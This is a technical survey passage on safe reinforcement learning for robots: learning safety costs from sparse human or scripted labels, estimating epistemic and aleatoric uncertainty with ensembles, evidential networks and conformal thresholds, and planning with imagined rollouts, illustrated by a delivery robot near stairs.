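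Because the errors only add cost, a policy that stays within budget under the ideal learned cost also stays within budget under the true cost. The proof requires feedback on every state and action, and it covers only steps that are unsafe in themselves. If one fast turn in 20 leads to a fall, such turns appear in 19 safe trips for each unsafe one. Their estimated probability of being safe is 0.95 and their learned cost is 0, so a safety critic would still have to connect the turn to the fall.

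### What the labels bought

RLSF shows the evaluator only those episodes that contain enough new states. It converts each state into a short binary code by recording which side of several random planes the state lies on, so similar states usually share a code. A state is new if no labelled state has the same code. As the agent's behaviour settles down, fewer episodes need labelling. With about 2,000 episodes to label, this rule led to better results than choosing episodes at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about.

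The number of episodes shown ranged from about 650 to 7,900, depending on the task. On seven tasks, one label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. The obstacle and driving tasks required a label for every step. The robots touched small obstacles too briefly for a label on a longer segment to show when the contact happened, and untrained drivers broke the rules so often that almost every long segment would have been unsafe. The task of driving a simple robot to a goal used 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or almost 8 million labels, all of which a script produced from the simulator's true cost.

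The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that was given the true cost. The first three tasks allow no violations, and the last two have cost limits of 40 and 35.

| Task | One label covers | Return, true cost | Return, RLSF | Violations or cost, true cost | Violations or cost, RLSF |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circle | Episode | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
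| Half-cheetah | Episode | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% of steps | 0.06% of steps |
| Walker | Episode | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
| Goal | Step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Push | Step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The paper reports that RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of the agent with the true cost on seven of 11 tasks. This comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because it uses RLSF's average over six runs but the other agent's best run. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, RLSF had fewer violations and earned less reward, as expected with an inflated cost. On the circle task, it had more violations and earned less reward.

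An overestimate of a state's danger can also persist, because the agent avoids states that look dangerous and so never collects the feedback that would show they are safe. When the experimenters kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, the agents became too cautious.

The learned cost also worked for another robot body. The experimenters learned it with Point, the benchmark's easiest robot to control, then froze it and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same task. Its input excluded speed and acceleration, so it depended only on readings of the surroundings. On the circle task, averaged over three runs, the four-legged robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps when trained with the learned cost and 0.63% when trained with the true cost, but its return was also lower, at 2.0 compared with 2.7. On the goal task, also averaged over three runs, it incurred a cost of 37.3 with the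 learned cost and 40.9 with the true cost, with returns of 1.20 and 1.45. Both bodies faced the same kind of hazard, so the experiment does not test whether the learned cost would detect an unfamiliar one.

### Spreading one stop over earlier steps

RLSF needs new labels throughout training, whereas *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses a fixed dataset that nobody can label further. A supervisor stopped each unsafe episode at its first unsafe step. Unsafe episodes have a total cost of 1 and safe episodes have a total cost of 0.

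The method trains a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary, to predict the episode's total cost. Let $\hat C_t$ be its prediction after step $t$. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction,

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},$$

with the prediction before the first step set to 0. The last step also gets whatever is missing from the correct total.

For the delivery robot's fall, suppose the prediction starts at 0.05, rises to 0.15 when the robot chooses the east corridor at step 200, jumps to 0.60 at the fast turn and reaches 0.90 just before the fall. Those rises give costs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30, and the fall gets the remaining 0.10, for a total of 1. On a trip through the same corridor that ends safely, the prediction later drops, which produces negative costs and brings the total back to 0.

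The paper proves that spreading the cost in this way leaves every policy's expected total cost unchanged, so the same policies stay within budget and the same one is best. The correction at the last step ensures this however bad the predictions are. Even a network that always predicts 0, which leaves the whole cost at the last step, satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the cost ends up on the right step. The proof adds up costs without discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$, moving a cost 100 steps earlier makes it count 2.7 times as much, so a learner that discounts costs is solving a slightly different problem.

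In practice, this gives a critic more to learn from. The tests used a simulated highway and a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. On the highway, a step was unsafe if the car came within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. Each dataset contained 5,000 episodes, mostly from agents trained without regard to safety, though the main highway test used an equal mix of trained and random drivers. An automatic check stood in for the supervisor and cut each unsafe episode off at the first violation.

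The experiment compared four agents trained with the same algorithm. One ignored safety, one used the single cost at the stop, one used the redistributed costs, and one used a classifier with two outputs. The classifier scored how likely a step was to appear in an unsafe episode and how likely it was to be the stopping point. The first output is close to RLSF's approach, but the comparison did not include RLSF itself.

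Redistribution led to fewer violations than the other methods on both tasks. The paper reports a roughly fivefold reduction but does not state the baseline. On the highway, the return did not differ significantly from that of the agent that ignored safety ($p=0.35$), but with so few training runs a moderate loss could easily go undetected. For each method, the experimenters tried five cost budgets and reported the policy with the fewest violations. Choosing that policy presumably required trial runs, which an engineer with only a fixed record could not make.

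Maps of the learned danger on the highway help explain the result. With a single cost at the stop, the critic's estimate stayed near zero even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle. With redistributed costs, the estimate rose gradually as the car approached another vehicle. Bad labels also harmed redistribution less than the single cost or the classifier, both when the experimenters moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps and when they flipped the labels of 20% of episodes. Under the strictest budget, the car avoided traffic by leaving the highway.

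### Estimating whether a violation has happened yet

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, break the estimate into factors instead of differences. A recurrent network gives each step a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated chance that the episode has had no violation so far:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } T)=\prod_{t\le T} f_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\ln f_t.$$

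A harmless step has a factor of 1 and a cost of 0. If the estimate drops from 0.95 to 0.38 in one step, the factor is 0.4 and the cost is 0.92. An engineer who wants 90% of episodes to be acceptable caps the expected total cost at $-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$, which is slightly stricter than requiring an average probability of 90%. Low and colleagues add up logarithms and keep each one at or above −7 to avoid the numerical problems that led to the change in RLSF's loss.

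The running summary lets the label depend on accumulated harm. If a supervisor accepts 25 steps in a danger zone but not 26, the network can learn this without being given the cost or the limit, whereas RLSF requires the limit.

The supervisor can also label an episode at checkpoints, such as every 20 steps. If no violation has occurred by step 400 but one has by step 420, it happened between steps 401 and 420. These labels help locate the fall at step 412 but not the fast turn at step 395, because the robot is still upright at step 400. Redistribution can give the turn a cost because its network predicts how the episode will end, not whether a violation has already happened.

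On 12 simulated tasks, with labels every 5 or 20 steps, TraCeS kept its average cost within the hidden limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, earned more reward on 11 of the tasks but exceeded the limit on five. On the eight tasks that RLSF's code supported, TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six and used fewer labelled episodes on six. RLSF had a lower cost on five, which is again consistent with a learned cost that is too high. Both methods started from networks trained on existing labelled data.

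Checkpoints make the problem much easier because they give a 1,000-step episode 50 labels. Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each episode, on four tasks and with five times as many labelled episodes.

| Task | Cost, checkpoints, 1,000 episodes | Cost, end label only, 5,000 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| Ant run | 23.0 | 26.6 |
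| Car run | 21.4 | 6.2 |

With end labels alone, the cost exceeded the limit of 25 on two of the four tasks, and it varied widely between runs on the half-cheetah task. This setting is the closest to having a supervisor who marks only whole trips, and its results are too uneven to rely on.

In one small test, a person labelled the episodes instead of a script, watching 100 per run and marking those in which the half-cheetah fell within 150 steps. After training in which it was rewarded only for staying upright, the half-cheetah avoided falling in 67% of test episodes with TraCeS and 50% with RLSF. Each method had three runs, and the TraCeS results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

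Like RLSF, TraCeS chooses which episodes to show, picking those whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled episodes per task, it stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks. With random selection, it still did so on ten, but exceeded the limit on the other two, where early episodes could contain large, concentrated violations.

### Asking about actions that the robot has not taken

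Credit assignment is unnecessary if the supervisor labels single actions, but this is practical only if the agent doesn't ask about all of them. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, propose an algorithm called SABRE that limits these questions. It starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards those that contradict the labels so far. Between episodes, it asks about an action in a visited state only if some of the remaining rules classify the action as safe and others as unsafe.

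Suppose the candidate rules are all speed limits, and the supervisor has said that driving across the landing at 0.4 metres per second is safe and that 1.6 is not. Some of the remaining limits allow 0.8 or 1.2 and others don't, so SABRE queries the supervisor about those speeds. All of them allow 0.2 and rule out 2.0, so it doesn't query those. The robot must have visited the landing, but it need not have driven across it at 1.2, so it can obtain unsafe labels without taking unsafe actions.

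During exploration, SABRE also rewards the agent for reaching informative states, where the remaining rules disagree, but restricts it to policies that all of those rules classify as safe. It trains the agent on its actual task only after exploration ends.

Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. They also prove that the final policy is safe and, with high probability, has an expected reward within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, but the bound on labels grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

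The proof assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, the supervisor's answers are always correct, and the agent knows one safe policy from the start, such as standing still. It also requires a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and limits on how complex the environment and the rules can be. If the safe speed depends on whether the floor is wet and every candidate rule ignores water, the guarantee does not hold. Bennett and colleagues describe their reliance on a correct set of rules and a known safe policy as a major limitation.

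The SABRE paper's only experiment was a small simulated task with four actions and five-step episodes. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, achieved a nearly optimal return by the end and requested labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The candidate rules included the true one by design. In a real building, the supervisor would have to recognise that a fast turn is dangerous before the robot falls, so the person would do much of the credit assignment instead of the algorithm.

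### Steps that only accompany accidents

Methods that learn from episode labels can assign a cost to a step that often precedes an accident but does not cause it. Suppose the clumsier robot sounds a warning tone when it detects an edge. The tone occurs on 18 of the 20 trips that end in a fall and on six of the 80 safe ones. With one label per trip, RLSF's estimate for the tone is the fraction of trips with the tone that were safe, $6/24=0.25$, so sounding it gets a cost. Redistribution would probably do the same, because the tone raises the network's predicted chance of a fall. An agent that controls the tone could then lower its cost by staying silent and driving just as fast.

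The association is still useful if the engineers only want an alarm, since a tone that precedes most falls is a good reason to slow down. It causes trouble when the agent trains against the learned cost, because the agent then tries to remove whatever the cost depends on. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference* acknowledges that its costs capture statistical associations, so they identify risky situations but not necessarily the actions that cause harm.

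More varied records help somewhat. Low and colleagues point out that a step which often appears in acceptable episodes gets little cost even when it also appears in unsafe ones. They argue that frequent checkpoints help for a similar reason, by providing safe stretches just before a violation for comparison. When they widened the interval between checkpoints from 20 steps to 100, a simulated walker's average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and its reward fell by 17%, while a four-legged robot did slightly better. For the delivery robot, though, a checkpoint at step 400 would mark both the tone and the fast turn as safe, because neither has led to a fall by then.

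To separate the effects of the tone and the fast turn, the engineers need trips on which the robot does one without the other. If the tone always accompanies a fast turn near an edge, ordinary trips will never contain that comparison, so someone has to change one action and keep everything else the same. In a simulator, the engineers could return to step 394 and replay the rest of the trip 100 times in each version. If the robot falls 40 times after a fast turn with the tone, 41 times after a fast turn without it, and twice after a slow turn with it, the fast turn is responsible for the falls, rather than the tone.

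The experiments on RLSF, redistribution and TraCeS do not include replays of this kind. The RLSF and TraCeS experiments compare the learned costs with the simulator's true cost. This tests whether the cost is assigned to the right step, but not whether changing that step would have prevented the violation.

The engineers could instead mute the tone at random on real trips. At the original robot's rate of one fall per 10,000 trips, a trial of 20,000 trips would produce about one fall with the tone and one without, which is far too few to compare. So they would have to rely on the simulator, and if it models the wet floor as dry, even the fast turn will look harmless.

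## Measuring how uncertain a prediction is

A learned cost is a single number that doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose the delivery robot's cost predictor estimates a 10% chance that a spot in the loading bay is unsafe. If one in ten recorded visits to similar spots ended in an unsafe event, the robot should keep away. If the record contains nothing similar, the 10% is little more than a guess, and the engineers should collect more data before relying on it.

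Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the environment, and it remains no matter how much data the robot collects.

### Unsure of the danger or of the next state

To judge an action, the robot needs a world model to predict the next state and a cost predictor to estimate whether that state is unsafe. Both kinds of uncertainty can affect either prediction.

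| Prediction | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Is this state unsafe? | The bay has an open edge, but every recorded fall was on the stairs | The floor looks the same to the sensors whether it is wet or dry |
| Which state comes next? | The robot has never driven on the new carpet | People open a door at unpredictable moments |

A world model can predict the next state with high confidence even when the cost predictor is highly uncertain whether that state is safe. The robot has crossed the loading bay often enough to predict exactly where it will roll, but it has no record of what happens at the edge. On new carpet in an empty meeting room, the world model's prediction of where the robot will stop may be uncertain, although nothing there can damage it. An agent that avoids uncertain dynamics would therefore avoid the carpet but not the edge. *Learning from World Feedback* reports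 that penalizing uncertain dynamics raised the collision rate from 26% to 34% in planning experiments.

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric also depends on the type of model and its inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. For a robot without a moisture sensor, uncertainty about whether the floor is wet is aleatoric. Once engineers add a sensor, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic, because data from more trips can reduce it. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, likewise say that high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data, not just more data.

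The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica and colleagues built a planner that is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, so that it explores, and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty, so that it avoids risk. The planner also has probabilistic safety constraints, without which such optimism would be reckless near a real stairwell. Their experiments indicated that separating the two kinds of uncertainty was essential to good performance.

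### Five classifiers that average 10%

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose five classifiers estimate the chance that a state is unsafe. They output 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.41 for one state, and all five output 0.10 for another. The average is 0.10 for both states, so an agent that uses only the average treats them alike.

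Entropy measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. If its chance is $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of about 0.693 at $p=0.5$. For $K$ classifiers with outputs $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and average $\bar p$, the epistemic part is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

$$U=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(p_k).$$

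The entropy of the classifiers' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which classifier was right.

| Outputs | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.41 | 0.325 | 0.221 | 0.104 |
| 0.10 five times | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

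About a third of the uncertainty about the first state is epistemic, compared with none for the second. The difference doesn't show whether the classifier that disagrees with the others is right. It may have learned that open edges are dangerous or just picked up a coincidence.

The same disagreement between predictions produces a larger epistemic part when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they usually are for rare hazards. Jain and Bates prove that with plenty of data, and a model that can represent the truth, $U$ is approximately the variance of the predictions divided by $2p(1-p)$. Adding 0.40 to each of the five uneven outputs raises their average to 0.50 without changing their spread, and the epistemic part falls from 0.104 to 0.051.

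These entropies are meaningful only if the outputs are probabilities. Engineers who trained with a class weight therefore have to correct the outputs for it first, or the outcomes of nearly safe states will look highly random.

### Ensembles of world models

A world model predicts positions and speeds, so engineers need a measure for continuous quantities. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts the next state as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its own mean and variance. For a single quantity, such as how far the robot rolls after braking, network $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the robot actually rolls a distance $x$, training minimises

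$$\frac{(x-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\ln\sigma_k^2.$$

A large error adds a lot to the loss when the predicted variance is small, while the logarithm penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. If the same action has scattered results, the loss is lowest when $\sigma_k^2$ matches the scatter. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), each network trains on a different random resample of the data. The variance each network predicts represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

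The total variance of the combined prediction is the sum of the two:

$$\text{total}=\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2+\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes this decomposition, in which the average variance is the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an ensemble of two networks predicts the braking distance. On a familiar but uneven floor, both predict 1.00 metre with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. On a new floor, one predicts 0.84 metres and the other 1.16, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. The total variance is 0.04 on both floors, since $0.20^2=0.12^2+0.16^2$. An engineer who measures the spread of random predictions from the ensemble will therefore get the same figure for the uneven floor and the new one.

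The variance of the means does distinguish them, but it ignores how precise each prediction is. A gap of 0.32 metres between the networks' means is large relative to a standard deviation of 0.12 metres but small relative to one of 1 metre.

### The Jensen-Rényi divergence

Subtracting average entropy from total entropy solves this problem too, because it compares whole distributions instead of their centres. The Jensen-Rényi divergence applies that subtraction to the networks' predicted distributions $f_1,\dots,f_K$:

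$$D=H_\alpha\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H_\alpha(f_k),\qquad H_\alpha(f)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\int f(x)^\alpha\,dx.$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, and the second is the mean entropy of the individual networks. As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ becomes ordinary entropy. $D$ rises when ignorance makes the networks' predictions conflict, but not when randomness makes them all unsure in the same way. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) used $D$ to choose where an agent should explore.

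Order 2 is convenient because it avoids an integral that has no exact formula. The ordinary entropy of a mixture contains the logarithm of a sum of Gaussians, so a computer has to estimate it by random sampling, which is slow when the state has hundreds of dimensions. At order 2, the integral contains only the square of the sum. Multiplying out that square gives products of pairs of Gaussians, each of which has a known integral. For two networks whose means are $\Delta$ apart and whose standard deviations are both $\sigma$, the result is

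$$D=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

On the familiar floor, $\Delta=0$ and $D=0$. On the new floor, $\Delta=0.32$ and $\sigma=0.12$, so $D\approx0.54$, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With the same $\Delta$ but a $\sigma$ of 1 metre, $D$ is only 0.013.

Shyam and colleagues tested whether noise would mislead their agent by adding a state with random outcomes to a chain of 50 states. The agent slowed down but still explored the chain. On continuous tasks, however, they moved each predicted variance 90% of the way towards a fixed upper limit, a fraction they chose by hand. They did this partly so that the agent wouldn't waste effort matching tiny variances in a nearly deterministic environment. As a result, their measure depended mostly on the gaps between the predicted means.

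Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compared several measures of uncertainty on a simulated car. They built a safety estimate with each measure and averaged its accuracy on safe states with its accuracy on unsafe ones. The Jensen-Rényi divergence, which measures ignorance, scored 0.94, and the variance of the means, a simpler measure of ignorance, scored 0.93. The largest predicted variance, which represents noise, did clearly worse at 0.83.

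Whether the measure covered the action also mattered, because a world model given an unfamiliar action can predict a next state that looks ordinary. In one example, the predicted car entered an area missing from the data and reappeared somewhere safe. Scores were 0.77 for a detector that measured only how typical each predicted state was and 0.92 for one that also considered the action.

Many robots see through cameras, and their world models compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state. Training several such models together is difficult because the compression changes during training, which changes what each network must predict. Seo and colleagues avoided this by freezing a trained world model and training five or ten small networks to predict its next latent state. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses disagreement between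 lightweight predictors as a practical sign of where a world model is reliable. However, the small networks may not share the main model's errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines further limits of estimates of epistemic uncertainty in latent models.

Another error appears when an agent predicts many steps ahead. A common method picks one network at random for each step, which adds the networks' disagreement to the predicted path as if it were randomness in the world. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that on a simple random walk, the predicted positions spread far more widely than the real ones. Safety filters such as UNISafe (Seo and colleagues) and Dyna-SAuR (described by Frauenknecht and colleagues) use measures of epistemic uncertainty to keep robots where their models are reliable.

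### Both kinds in one forward pass

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. Evidential learning instead trains a single network to output a prediction together with the amount of evidence for it. A cost predictor of this type can output two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, that act like counts of unsafe and safe examples. Its estimated risk is $p=a/(a+b)$, and the variance of that estimate is

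$$\frac{p(1-p)}{a+b+1}.$$

Outputs of $(1,9)$ and $(10,90)$ both give a risk of 10%, but the standard deviation is 0.09 for the first and 0.03 for the second, which represents stronger evidence.

For a continuous quantity, the network typically outputs a mean and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about both the mean and the variance of the quantity. The two kinds of uncertainty are

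$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

so $\nu$ acts like the number of observations behind the mean. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Plasticity in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, applied evidential learning to a network that estimates future reward, in environments that change over time.

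These formulas don't guarantee a correct split. Training fits the network's predictions to the observed outcomes, and the width of those predictions depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, the settings $\nu=1,\beta=0.02$ and $\nu=4,\beta=0.032$ fit the outcomes equally well. Both have a total variance of 0.04, but the epistemic share is a half under the first and a fifth under the second. Which setting the network learns depends on extra terms in the loss and on how the network generalises, so engineers need to test the split on data they know is unfamiliar to the network.

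*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MUARL, which adds evidential learning to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a latent world model. The world model estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one forward pass. The planner samples many action sequences, scores them by their predicted results, and combines them, giving more weight to those with better scores. It lowers a sequence's score for predicted safety costs and for model uncertainty, with a separate multiplier for each penalty. The multipliers adapt during training, like the penalty factor $\lambda$ in other constrained methods.

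On a simulated car-steering task, MUARL detected inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs) markedly better than ensembles or a method that estimates how common each input is. On navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, versions of MUARL stayed within the safety constraints more often and had lower total penalties for unsafe behavior than both agents without a world model and other model-based methods. Task performance remained competitive, and the extra computation was modest.

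The evidence for an advantage over ensembles comes from one simple driving task. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat full ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, although they find that some single-network methods that need less computation detect unfamiliar data very well. MUARL is good evidence that a planner can use evidential estimates in real time, but it does not yet show that they are more reliable than an ensemble's on other robots.

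### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

A divergence of 0.54 is hard to interpret without a threshold above which a prediction counts as too uncertain. Conformal prediction sets that threshold using data held out of training. It works with almost any score, and *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) lists the distance to the nearest recorded examples as an alternative to ensemble disagreement.

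Suppose the engineers hold out 100 ordinary delivery trips of 500 steps each. They compute the world model's uncertainty at every step and give each trip a score that 95% of its steps don't exceed. They then sort the 100 trip scores. For a target of 95%, the threshold $\hat\epsilon$ is the score at position

$$\lceil 0.95\times(100+1)\rceil=96,$$

counting from the smallest. If a new trip comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than $\hat\epsilon$ is therefore at least $96/101$, or about 95%.

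The calculation treats a whole trip as one example because the steps within a trip are related. If a wheel sticks one morning, all 500 steps of that trip may have high uncertainty, but they are evidence of only one problem. Ranking individual steps would assume that their order doesn't matter, which is false when each state depends on the ones before it. Ranking trips requires only the weaker assumption that the order of the trips doesn't matter.

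The engineers could instead score each trip by its most uncertain step. Seo and colleagues found that a few noisy estimates then dominated the scores and made the threshold too high, so the detector accepted too many unfamiliar steps. They therefore ignored the most uncertain 5% of steps in their simulated tasks and the most uncertain 10% on a real robot arm.

The resulting guarantee covers false alarms on familiar data. At least 95% of ordinary trips should have alarms on no more than 5% of their steps, which allows 25 false alarms on a 500-step trip. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration trips. Seo and colleagues calibrated the robot arm with only 30 trajectories and a target of 90%, which leaves about a 4% chance that the true rate is below 80%.

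The calculation uses no unfamiliar examples, so it can't limit how many unfamiliar hazards the detector misses. For example, a detector that gives every step a score of 1 gets a threshold of 1, raises no false alarms and satisfies the guarantee, but never detects anything. The guarantee also stops holding once the robot changes its route or policy, because new trips no longer come from the same source as the held-out ones.

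Seo and colleagues argue that a step above the threshold can be reliably classed as unfamiliar (out-of-distribution), because few familiar steps are above it. But the inference fails if unfamiliar steps are even rarer, just as most hazard alarms are false when hazards are rare. If one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar and 5% of familiar steps are above the threshold, at most about 2% of the steps above it are unfamiliar.

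With the calibrated threshold, the safety estimate in the car experiment correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85%. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the unsafe area, so an alarm for unfamiliar data could also serve as an alarm for danger. This wouldn't work for a hazard on a familiar route.

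### When every network agrees and is wrong

The loading bay is on a familiar route, and after 300 crossings without a fall, all five cost classifiers may output 0.001 there. The difference between the entropies is then zero, and the aleatoric part is close to zero. By the rule of three, though, 300 crossings without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to about 1%. The true risk could therefore be ten times the classifiers' estimate, and neither part of the ensemble's uncertainty would show it.

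The classifiers agree because they learn from the same labels and usually have the same design. Shyam and colleagues say only that models *could* disagree where the data don't justify a prediction. Jain and Bates show that an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data, captures only the uncertainty due to randomness in training, not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. In their classification experiments, training randomness was the larger component, which helps explain why ensembles often work. But neither component accounts for a hazard that is absent from every sample. Larger networks may not help either, since *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* reports that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as models grow.

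Resampling the record helps only if the record contains at least one fall. Engineers resample by drawing a new training set of the same size at random, with replacement, and each new set has about a 63% chance of including any given example. If the record contained one fall in the bay, there would be an 89% chance that some of the five classifiers trained on that fall and others didn't, which could make them disagree about the bay. If it contained no falls there, all five would train only on safe crossings of the bay, however many times the engineers resampled.

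## Predicting future hazards with imagined rollouts

With a world model, the agent can look for hazards in states it has not reached. It takes a state from its record and lets its policy choose an action. The world model predicts the next state, the policy chooses another action, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps, called the horizon. The cost predictor scores each imagined state. The agent can then train its policy on the imagined steps as if they had happened, or compare several imagined rollouts and act on the best one.

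In the earlier wet-floor example, the robot is one metre from the top step, moving at 1.5 metres per second, and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second. If each step of the world model covers a tenth of a second, the imagined robot under full braking travels about 0.63 metres in five steps and is still upright. In ten steps it travels $1.5\times1-\tfrac12\times1^2=1$ metre, so it reaches the edge, still moving at 0.5 metres per second. A five-step rollout therefore contains no unsafe state for the cost predictor to flag, but an 11-step rollout contains the fall. If every other sequence of actions also ends in a fall, the agent has identified the starting state as infeasible without a real fall.

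Starting from recorded states keeps the rollouts short. The world model would need hundreds of predictions to reach the stairs from the beginning of a 500-step trip, but only a few from a recorded state on the landing.

### How large the penalty must be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) introduced an early version of this procedure, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). SMBPO learns the world model, but an engineer must specify which states are unsafe, such as those in which the robot has fallen over. The engineer doesn't have to specify the infeasible states, which depend on how the robot moves.

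The analysis assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an infeasible state leads to an unsafe one within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does. For a braking vehicle, $H$ is at most the time it needs to stop. The delivery robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so if it is going to slide over the edge, it will do so within 15 steps.

SMBPO changes the reward so that an agent in an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. To find how large $C$ must be, compare the best outcome from an infeasible state with the worst outcome from a safe one. From an infeasible state, the agent earns at most the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H$ steps and then pays the penalty forever:

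$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{\max}-\sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t C=\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

From a safe state, the agent can avoid unsafe states forever. At worst, it earns the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step, for a return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe path is always better if

$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H<r_{\min},$$

which rearranges to

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

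With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 when $H=10$, 1.73 when $H=100$, and 151 when $H=500$. At the ten-step threshold, a robot that earns the top reward for ten steps and then falls collects 9.56 in discounted reward and loses 9.56 in discounted penalties, so its return is 0, the same as if it stood still forever. A longer delay before the fall requires a larger penalty because discounting shrinks later penalties more.

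The formula is exact for comparing a safe state with an infeasible one. But an agent still in a safe state can earn one more reward as it takes the action that leads to the infeasible state, so strictly the bound needs $H+1$ instead of $H$. This raises the first two figures to 0.12 and 1.76. Thomas and colleagues leave out the extra step in their proof, but it makes little practical difference.

Unlike an ordinary penalty factor, the rule gives engineers a value they can calculate before training. However, it assumes that nothing is random. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an immediate fall. With $C=0.11$, the return after a fall is $-0.11/0.01=-11$, while the highest possible return is 100, so a fall lowers the return by at most 111. The expected loss from taking the shortcut is therefore at most about 0.011. A robot that maximises this reward would take the shortcut for any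 gain above 0.011, roughly a hundredth of the top reward for one step.

Thomas and colleagues also extend the result to an imperfect world model that outputs a set of possible next states, which always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has an estimated return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar places, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

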